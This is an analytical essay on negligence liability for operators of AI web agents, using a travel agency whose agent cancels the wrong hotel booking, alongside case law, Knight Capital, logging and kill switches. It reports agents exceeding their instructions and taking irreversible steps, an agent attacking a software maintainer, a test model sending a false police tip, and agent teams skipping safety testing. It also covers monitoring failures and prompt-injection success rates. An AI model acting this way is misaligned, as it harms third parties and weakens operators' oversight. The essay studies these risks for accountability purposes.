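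The speed and scale at which AI agents operate make them hard to monitor. Following a fast agent closely is expensive, and some of its decisions are hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out the circularity of building such systems to improve on human performance and then relying on humans to check them. He concludes that human oversight is not enough on its own. He sees promise in using AI systems as monitors, but warns that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that people may trust the arrangement too much.

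The Anthropic experiment supports both parts of that view. The automated check did far better than people, but it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

An operator should give an agent less power if it acts too fast for anyone to supervise, so Kolt's argument would be a weak defence for failing to supervise it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that unpredictability does not excuse a deployer. Published incidents show that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible steps, so the kind of harm is foreseeable even if the exact mistake is not. In their view, a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They propose a technical system for this purpose, but their legal argument doesn't depend on anyone adopting it.

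The reply is convincing in negligence because the law directs its incentives at the operator, which does care about money. The travel agency chose to give its agent a login that could cancel any booking the agency could see. If the agency knew that nobody could follow the agent's work, that choice looks more careless.

Limiting an agent's powers does not prevent every mistake, though. An agent that can cancel only the choir's rooms might still cancel them when the choir had just asked what cancelling would cost. Each limit also makes the agent less useful, and a court would have to weigh that loss against the risk.

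### Teams of agents

Operators increasingly divide a job among several agents. At the travel agency, one agent might read the emails, another find the booking and a third cancel it. If each agent checks only its own step, all three may follow their instructions and still cancel the wrong guests' booking.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

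The teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gaps were one and five points. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is or from a test on a different task.

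The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a pattern long known in human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a danger they had found if it was outside their own part of the job. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team. The explanation was much weaker for the news recommender.

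Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a "safety lead", an agent responsible for the whole result and free to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to put safety in competition with a business goal, so the figures may not apply to an office that handles bookings.

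To defend itself, the travel agency would need evidence that the second agent's review of the cancellation worked, not just that it took place. Anthropic's automated check and the reviewers in these teams were both AI, but the check had one narrow job and could block an action, which may explain part of the difference. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole result, from the client's email to the cancelled room, and legally that remains the operator, whichever agent it appoints as safety lead.

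### When would a nominal supervisor satisfy a court?

A supervisor who approves everything without looking would probably satisfy a court only if the operator did not need a supervisor. The operator may not need one if the agent's actions cost little and are easy to reverse, or if automatic limits have already removed the serious risks.

If the operator relies on the supervisor to prevent serious harm, a court is likely to ask whether that was realistic. Courts have long expected employers to plan for predictable inattention. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1953), a window cleaner standing on an outside sill fell when the window he was holding closed on his fingers. The House of Lords held his employer liable for leaving him to guard against this himself instead of devising a safer method. Lord Oaksey remarked that familiarity often makes workers careless about the risks of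 their job. The case concerned a duty to an employee, but the point about habit applies equally to a clerk approving the two-hundredth request of the day.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than the operator's policy states if a person approves its requests as a matter of course. Its evidence of real review includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject requests, and whether the screen shows the consequences. The operator can also add harmless, correct and seriously wrong test requests to the queue, use software to stop them from taking effect, and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers catch. This test is the most informative because a low rejection rate may only mean that the agent is usually right.

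Suppose the travel agency's clerk handled 200 requests a day, each showing only a booking number, and approved most of them within three seconds. The agency would find it hard to call that supervision. Its case would be much stronger if the clerk handled only the ten cancellations a day, saw the names of the guest and the client on each, could reject any of them, and had caught most of the planted errors in recent tests.

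A court should expect less supervision from a consumer, who has no staff to test the agent and often sees only the screen the developer designed. In Yan's study, ordinary people who tried to supervise every action still let through about 40% of the excessive ones. A consumer who reads the agent's requests but sometimes misjudges one may well have taken reasonable care.

Real supervision can also expose a business to a claim it would otherwise avoid, because an employer is vicariously liable for a clerk's negligent approval but not for an AI agent's mistake. If no clerk was involved, a hotel that lost a booking would have to show that the business was careless to leave the clerk out. The hotel could often show this for actions as hard to reverse as cancelling a group booking in June.

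## What must the operator record, watch for and be able to stop?

An operator that owes a duty of care owes it for as long as its agent runs. It will usually need a record of what the agent did and on whose authority, a warning when the agent behaves oddly, automatic limits, and someone who can stop the agent quickly. No court appears to have laid down this list for web agents. The most detailed comparison comes from stock trading, where a faulty program cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

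### Why care continues after launch

An operator may have a good excuse the first time its agent makes a particular kind of mistake, but the excuse is much weaker the second time. Under the Hand formula, harm now looks more probable, and the burden of preventing it is smaller because the operator knows where to look.

In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tall gum tree on a farm in Western Australia. The owner, Goldman, cut the tree down but left it to burn out when he could have doused it with water. The wind rose and spread the fire to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council held him liable even though he had not started the fire, because he knew of the danger and could easily have removed it. It added that the law expects less of an owner with few resources. An operator has less excuse than Goldman because it launched the agent itself. However, Goldman's neighbours lost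 property, while the hotel and the walking club in the booking example lost only money.

Claimants will therefore look for proof of what the operator knew. After the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a software maintainer, its operator told it to behave better but left it running. If the agent had then attacked someone else, that person could have used the instruction to show that the operator knew of the danger. What OpenAI allegedly knew about its own agents is at issue in pending lawsuits.

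Negligence law covers what a reasonable operator would have discovered as well as what the operator knew, so choosing not to monitor an agent is a poor way to avoid liability.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong with SMARS, a program Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installing an update missed one of the program's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function this code relied on to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the code.

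On 1 August, new orders triggered the old code. While handling 212 small customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. The loss was over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute.

Knight had chances to prevent this. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing stopped SMARS when the account exceeded that limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

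Nobody had written a procedure for disconnecting the program, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block certain orders before they go out, including orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year. In the first case the SEC brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

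### The parts of a monitoring system

**The log.** Das, an engineer at a company that sells security and compliance software, recommends in *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era* (2026) that operators record the agent's identity, the user it acted for, its tools, the data it sent out and its reasoning at each step. The reasoning is the least reliable of these, because the text a model generates before acting may not reflect what actually led to the action. In a dispute with a stranger, it matters more that the log links each action to an instruction and a permission. The travel agency's log might have looked like this:

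| Entry | The June cancellation |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The choir's email asking to cancel its ten rooms |
| Permission | Portal login, limited by the terms to the agency's own clients |
| Action | Ten rooms cancelled |
| Guest on the booking | Walking club |
| Approved by | Nobody |

A program could have spotted before the cancellation that the guest on the booking was not the client who sent the instruction, or a clerk could have spotted it the next morning. If the agency kept no log showing this, the hotel could argue that the agency had no way to find its agent's mistakes in time to correct them. A log that nobody can search is little better than no log. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells federal agencies to plan their logs around whether they can use them when an attack comes, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

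**Alerts.** An operator can set alerts for unusual volume, such as thirty cancellations in an hour, or for unusual targets, such as a guest who is not on the client list. Only the second kind would have caught the single cancellation in the booking example. If the operator has no alerts, a claimant can argue that there were warning signs and that the operator had set up its system so that nobody would see them. Alerts that nobody reads may be more damaging, because they leave dated proof in the operator's own files that its system detected the problem. An operator is better off with a few alerts that someone must answer than with hundreds that staff routinely delete.

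**Automatic limits.** Suppose a fault made the agent cancel the wrong group booking twice a minute, and each mistake cost strangers £2,640, as in the example. If nobody noticed for 45 minutes, the loss would be £237,600. A software limit of ten cancellations a day would have capped it at £26,400. Without such a limit, a claimant can argue that even if the first few errors were excusable, the eleventh and all later ones happened because the operator had set no limit.

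The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that entered it. The travel agency could make a similar comparison with little effort, by checking that the agent never cancels more bookings than clients have asked it to.

Official advice makes it harder to call such limits excessive. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting agents. According to a passage quoted by TinyFish, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

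**A way to stop.** The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, and running drills. Closing the browser window may not stop an agent that runs on a remote server, and a scheduled task may restart it later. The operator also has to revoke the agent's credentials, since a copy or a second agent may still be using them. Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm, for example if the agent has cancelled a family's old rooms but not yet booked the new ones. Operators find these problems by testing. If an operator discovers a fault and has no working way to stop the agent, it becomes easier to blame the operator for everything the agent does afterwards.

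An operator should name someone who may stop the agent without asking a manager first, and who can be reached whenever it is running. Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing, but the firm had given them no procedure to follow. The SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A small travel agency could switch the agent off when the office closes. If it lets the agent work through the weekend with nobody on call, a claimant can argue that it chose to leave the agent unsupervised for two days. A consumer can hardly keep someone on call, but can avoid leaving an agent that can use a payment card running overnight.

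### Where the comparison with Knight breaks down

Rule 15c3-5 binds brokers, and the SEC enforces it to protect the financial system. The SEC did not have to prove that Knight owed anyone a duty of care, or that anyone else had lost money. Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so some investors paid more than they otherwise would have and others paid less. Those who paid more would have faced the same obstacle as the hotel if they had sued in negligence, because their loss was purely financial.

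Knight's program also failed visibly, because it repeated itself millions of times, whereas an agent's mistake may look exactly like its ordinary work. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares and could afford controls that a travel agency can't. Because Knight settled, no court tested the SEC's findings.

A claimant can still use the case as evidence of what people already knew. Since at least 2013, anyone running software that acts faster than people can follow has been able to read in a public document why a limit must be able to stop the program automatically.

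### How logs work as evidence

A good log can win the case for the operator. If it shows that the agent submitted the choir's booking number and that the portal cancelled the club's rooms anyway, the fault probably lies with the portal company. The log can also show that the operator tested the agent and acted on earlier warnings. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, a litigation consultant, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of poor safeguards.

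Ferguson remarks that audit trails "tell the real story", so the same log can also cause the operator to lose the case. It might show that the agent had identified the club before it cancelled the rooms, or that a clerk had approved the request in two seconds.

Courts will give a log more weight if the operator could not have altered it. The operator can add to each entry a code calculated from the previous one, so that an entry changed later no longer matches the code that follows it. It can also store a copy with an outside company. The portal's own records would also show that the cancellation came from the agency's account, but not why.

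Destroying records is risky once someone is likely to sue. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the records are lost and cannot be replaced. The judge can order whatever is needed to offset the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can also tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. An operator whose system deletes logs every thirty days therefore has to switch the deletion off when a serious complaint arrives.

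The rule does not cover records that never existed, but English law gives claimants some help with those. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman said that noise on the company's ships had damaged his hearing. The company should have measured the noise but never did. The Court of Appeal held that if a defendant's breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain, the defendant risks that the court will find the facts against it. The hotel could use this argument only if reasonable care required the agency to keep a log. Reasonable care probably did require one, because the agent could cancel bookings by itself.

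### What data-protection law allows an operator to keep

Data-protection law doesn't allow an operator to record everything forever, even though that would be the safest course in a lawsuit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a similar form in the UK, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as it needs it. A screenshot of the hotel's calendar would show the names of guests who have nothing to do with the travel agency. A log with hundreds of such screenshots could also cause harm if someone stole it.

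The law sets no single period for keeping logs. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI will require deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but those rules would not cover a booking agent. In England a claimant usually has six years to sue in negligence for financial loss, so an operator could reasonably keep a short entry for each action, like the one in the table, for six years and delete screenshots after a few weeks unless someone complains. The log should not contain passwords or card numbers.

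The operator can refuse a request to erase someone's data to the extent that it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. People can ask for a copy of the data held about them, so before deciding whether to sue, the club's organiser might learn from the agency's log what happened. The GDPR does not apply to consumers who run an agent for purely personal purposes.

### What the operator owes after an incident

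The travel agency's mistake cost the hotel, the club and the choir £5,040 in total, and almost all of that loss was still avoidable for some time after the mistake. A phone call to the hotel the next morning would probably have saved the club's booking, and the choir could still have cancelled its own booking before the deadline.

When an agent makes a mistake, the operator should stop it before investigating the cause. Knight tried to diagnose its fault while the system was still running, and its first repair made the fault worse. The operator should then preserve the logs, the agent's instructions and the model version, since an update may make the mistake impossible to reproduce.

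Whether the operator must tell the people affected depends on the harm. If the agent emails a client's medical letter to a stranger, the GDPR generally gives the operator 72 hours from discovery to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the client is high, the operator must tell the client too. Every American state has a law requiring notice of some data breaches. No equally clear rule requires the operator to tell a hotel that the agent cancelled a booking by mistake. The operator would still be unwise to stay silent, because the hotel's losses grow until it finds out.

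Prompt notice also depends on prompt detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic detected the tip.

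Some laws give partial protection to operators, who often fear that an apology or a repair will be treated as an admission of fault. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology or an offer of redress is not in itself an admission of negligence. In American federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was careless, but may use it for other purposes, such as showing that the defendant controlled the system. When a German company fixed its chatbot after a complaint, the court in Hamm took the fix as showing that the company controlled the chatbot.

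An internal investigation carries more risk because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report that helps to prevent the next incident can also show a claimant what the company knew and when. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1980), a railway had prepared a report on a fatal collision partly to improve safety and partly for its lawyers. The House of Lords ordered the railway to give the report to the victim's widow because preparing for litigation had not been its main purpose. An operator that investigates properly must therefore expect the other side to read its report.

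The operator should still investigate, because fixing only the immediate fault leaves it exposed if a similar one causes harm. Ten months before its collapse, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but, the SEC found, did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send out erroneous orders. If the travel agency corrects only how its agent reads one hotel's calendar, the next hotel harmed by a similar error will have strong evidence against it.

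### The White House message of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI (which the administration calls "super intelligence"), told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed the false police tip, and also that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The task force's four leaders, including Ferguson, warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

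The message has little legal force of its own. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Congress has not written the demand into law, and no agency has made it a regulation. Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Agencies can still use their existing powers, including the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices.

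The task force's message also creates no right to compensation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Injured people must therefore rely on existing law, with all its gaps. A claimant could cite the message as evidence that prompt reporting and repair are reasonable, but the evidence would be weak against a travel agency because the task force was addressing AI companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

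Some places legally require incident reporting, but the rules have gaps. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that, at the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report.

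The task force may since have softened its approach. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, says the task force urged agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. This has not been confirmed elsewhere. Even if it is true, a limit on regulatory liability would not prevent a person harmed by an agent from suing or asking to see the report.

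## When does an unexpected action still lead to liability?

An operator can be liable for an unexpected action by its agent. The claimant has to show that the operator's carelessness caused the harm and that a reasonable operator would have foreseen harm of that general kind, but usually not that anyone could have foreseen how it would happen. An agent's strange behaviour is therefore a poor defence in itself, though it can leave the claimant unable to prove what went wrong.

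### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a hospital doctor carelessly sent a vomiting night watchman home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The hospital was not liable because treatment would have come too late to save him. According to Freshfields, the UKJT considers this test generally flexible enough for harm caused by AI.

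The careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. Ramakrishnan notes that scholars sometimes call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation". The travel agency's agent cancelled the walking club's rooms, but running an agent is not careless in itself. The hotel has to name a precaution that the agency should have taken and show that this precaution would probably have prevented the cancellation.

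| Precaution the agency left out | Would it have saved the club's rooms? |
|---|---|
| Software that rejects any booking not on the client list | Yes |
| A clerk who sees the names of the guest and the client before approving | Probably |
| A trial of the agent on 100 old bookings | Probably not, if it makes this mistake once in 500 bookings |

At that error rate, a trial on 100 bookings has only an 18% chance of revealing the mistake. The agency would need to try about 350 bookings to have a better than even chance of seeing it. A court could therefore find the agency careless for not testing its agent and still reject a claim based on the missing test. The hotel should rely on the client-list check instead, because it works whatever led the agent to the wrong booking.

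Causation alone would make defendants liable for too much. Suppose the walking club's minibus crashes on the way to its replacement hotel. The minibus would have been on a different road without the cancellation, but the crash is outside the scope of the agency's liability because the danger of road accidents is not what made it careless to let an agent cancel strangers' bookings.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

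In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship drifted to a wharf in Sydney Harbour where men were welding. The oil caught fire and damaged the wharf. An older English rule would have made the ship's operators liable for every direct result of their carelessness. The Privy Council replaced it with liability only for the kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Fouling of the wharf was foreseeable, but the trial judge had found that the operators could not be expected to know the oil would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire damage. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won their later case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, with better evidence about what an engineer would have known.

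*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows how little the exact sequence of events matters. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps to explore. The lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords allowed the claim because, although nobody could have foreseen the explosion, a child playing with a paraffin lamp might easily burn himself.

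In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash might have burned someone, but none did. A minute or two later, a chemical change in the cover made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. Nobody had known that this could happen, and the Court of Appeal held that an eruption was a different danger from a splash. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, and an operator whose agent caused a strange enough accident would rely on it.

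In the United States, section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits liability to harm that results from the "risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The section is written for physical harm, but a court could apply the same test to financial loss. New York's highest court took a similar approach in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove through a flimsy barrier into a roadworks site, and hit a worker, who was then splashed with boiling enamel. The contractor should have put up a proper barrier to keep cars out, so it did not matter why this car came in or how it hurt the worker.

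American juries have some freedom in deciding whether an unexpected action leads to liability. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on agents and American negligence law, notes that claims can still fail if the harm happened through an unexpected chain of events, but courts have accepted some very odd chains. In *Bunting v. Hogsett* (1891), a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger, and the court considered the injury foreseeable.

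### Abungu's answer to "nobody could have predicted it"

Abungu expects defendants to argue that the agent reached the harmful result in a way too new or obscure for anyone to foresee. Some scholars take this argument seriously. Yavar Bathaee, for example, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its builders cannot.

Abungu replies that the unpredictability comes from "abstraction choices", the decisions engineers make about what to leave out when they define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, doesn't consider where the beans come from. AI developers could use simpler systems whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, but they choose large neural networks because these are more accurate. They also choose to give an agent a goal instead of scripting every step. In Abungu's view, developers who accept unpredictability in return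 for performance should not be able to use it as a defence.

The proposed reform concerns whether a judge or a jury decides if the harm was foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. A dissenting judge would have treated foreseeability as part of proximate cause, which juries usually decide. States still disagree. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty, while New York judges look closely at the facts and can dismiss a case before a jury hears it.

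Abungu wants judges in states like New York to treat all personal injuries caused by the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of a developer's agent as a single broad category of foreseeable harm. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The family would not have to show at the outset that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. But a jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was a foreseeable result.

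The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to imposing duties without regard to foreseeability, partly because people cannot take precautions against harm they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that the reform would also help injured people get a hearing and might encourage developers to build more transparent systems. The second benefit is doubtful for web agents because a transparent system such as a decision tree cannot do most of what they do, so for many tasks developers can only build an opaque agent or none.

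The defence may also be less common than scholars fear. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer responded to a complaint about dangerously misaligned behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

Abungu's proposal covers only developers and personal injury, so it would not help the hotel or the walking club. Its reasoning partly extends to operators, though. The travel agency chose an agent over software with fixed steps and decided what the agent could change, although it did not choose the neural network.

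### Two ways to describe the cancelled booking

The travel agency would describe the risk narrowly, arguing that no one could have foreseen that an agent would mistake a walking club for a choir because each had ten rooms at the same hotel on the same weekend. The hotel would describe it more broadly, as the risk that an agent able to cancel any booking it can see will sometimes cancel the wrong one, which almost any operator could foresee.

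Courts cannot decide whether harm was foreseeable by always describing it at the same level of detail. Any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, while a description as broad as "the agent might do some harm" would make everything foreseeable. English judges faced this problem in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council had left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the foreseeable danger was that children would fall through the planks, and rejected the claim. The House of Lords described the danger as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and ruled for the boy.

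Section 29 suggests choosing the description that matches the purpose of the missing precaution. A check against the client list would stop the agent from cancelling strangers' bookings for any reason, including a misread calendar or a mistyped number. The hotel's description matches that purpose, so the cancellation falls within the risk.

The same method also limits liability. Suppose the agent had left the rooms alone but emailed other hotels to say that the club's organiser was a fraudster. The organiser could not base a claim on the missing client-list check, because that check has nothing to do with false accusations. They would have to point to some other carelessness, such as letting the agent write to outsiders without review.

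Mandagere reports the UKJT's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. This view concerns breach, so it does not conflict with *Hughes*. A programmer is not careless for failing to fix a fault that nobody could have known about. This helps an operator less, because an operator can limit a login without predicting how the agent will go wrong.

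### Does the agent's own decision break the chain?

A defendant can sometimes escape liability because a later event, called an intervening act, was the real cause of the harm. An operator might argue that the agent's own decision was an intervening act. Mandagere reports that the UKJT compares an autonomous AI to a child. An adult who carelessly lets a child cause harm usually remains liable, even if the child acted deliberately.

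*Legal Causation and AI*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, points out that if an AI could count as an intervening agent, people could avoid liability by using one. By contrast, according to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does when operating that way.

### When an outsider tricks the agent

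A claim is harder to win when a prompt injection caused the harm, because a person caused it deliberately. Freshfields explain that the UKJT believes a criminal's independent decision will usually break the chain of causation, but may not if the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse.

English courts applied that exception in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a house went out for two hours and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because locking the door was meant to prevent theft. American courts follow a similar rule when the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk that someone else would do wrong.

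Whether a travel agency resembles the decorator depends partly on how likely the attack was. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that 23.6% of test attacks on its browser agent succeeded without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, which it said was still a meaningful risk. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that year in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. These rates come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable, and they can change with each new model.

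A low attack success rate may give little protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers can prevent by keeping commands separate from data. Language models do not enforce that separation, so the agency thought there might never be a complete fix for prompt injection. It advised organisations to limit what a model can do if someone tricks it.

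This assessment makes it hard for an operator whose agent reads strangers' emails to call an attack unforeseeable. But if no product stops every attack, a successful one does not prove that the operator was careless. A court would have to look at how much damage the operator had allowed a tricked agent to do.

Suppose a fraudster's email leads the agent to cancel the club's rooms. The client-list check would have stopped this, so the travel agency is in much the same position as the decorator. Now suppose the agency had the check in place, and the fraudster forged a convincing email from the choir asking to cancel its own rooms. A careful clerk might have believed it too, so the agency probably was not careless.

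### Opaque models and runs that nobody can repeat

The Law Gazette reports that the UKJT has warned that "liability gaps" may emerge when claimants have to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. Often nobody can say why a large model chose one action over another. Ramakrishnan thinks courts seldom need to know. They judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates. They judge employers by how they trained and supervised staff, and have never needed to explain what happened in an employee's brain to do so.

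It can also be impossible to repeat what the agent did. Many models generate their text partly at random, so the same instruction can produce different actions. The website may have changed since the accident, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Mandagere reports that the UKJT expects expert evidence, especially from experiments, to fill some of these gaps in the evidence.

An experiment can be useful without reproducing the accident. Suppose the hotel argues that the agency should have told its agent to check the guest's name. An expert runs the agent 1,000 times on a copy of the calendar without that instruction, and it cancels the wrong rooms 30 times. With the instruction, it does so 10 times. The instruction would have prevented about 20 of the 30 errors, so the chance that it would have prevented this one is roughly 67%. That is enough in a civil case, where the claimant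 has to show that the instruction would more likely than not have prevented the error. If the agent had made only 15 errors without the instruction and still 10 with it, the chance would be 33% and the claim would fail.

Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. The UKJT relies on *Keefe*, the case of the shipping company that never measured its noise, and suggests a similar approach to a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an AI's output was reliable. A California court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant could make a similar argument against an operator that should have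 kept a log.

American courts sometimes relax the ordinary rules even when no records are missing. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi held that when conduct is careless because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, this is enough to support a finding that the carelessness caused it. The danger is that a defendant may pay for harm that would have happened anyway.

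### Several possible causes

Sometimes harm has several possible causes, and the evidence does not show which is most likely. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby became almost blind. The excess oxygen was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords held that courts could not presume the hospital's mistake was the cause merely because it had added to the risk, and ordered a new trial.

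*Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) is the main exception. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed a cancer that scientists could not trace to any one employer. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. The UKJT suggests that courts might also take a different approach to causation when an AI's "black box" nature makes it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened.

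Courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, however, and there is good reason not to extend it to every opaque model. Experts can run a model thousands of times under different conditions, which they could not do with a worker's exposure to asbestos. A general exception would also favour claimants whenever software was involved, even if ordinary evidence could have established causation.

The UKJT's final statement also discusses "material contribution to damage". Mishcon de Reya explain that this applies when several parties, each in breach of a duty, contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. For example, suppose ten operators each carelessly let an agent send a hotel's website 100 requests a second, and the site fails at 600. The site would still have failed if any one agent had sent nothing, because the other nine sent 900 requests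 a second in total. Under the ordinary test all ten operators would escape liability, but under this principle each could be liable.

The UKJT sees "no reason in principle" why courts, which already use this approach in some industrial disease and medical cases, could not use it for AI. One objection is that a minor contributor may have to pay for the whole loss and then try to recover shares from the others. The principle also does not help a claimant who cannot show that a particular defendant contributed at all. It is unnecessary in the booking example because the cancellation would not have happened without both the agent's mistake and the portal's failure to enforce its own rule, so the agency and the portal company would each have caused it under the ordinary test.

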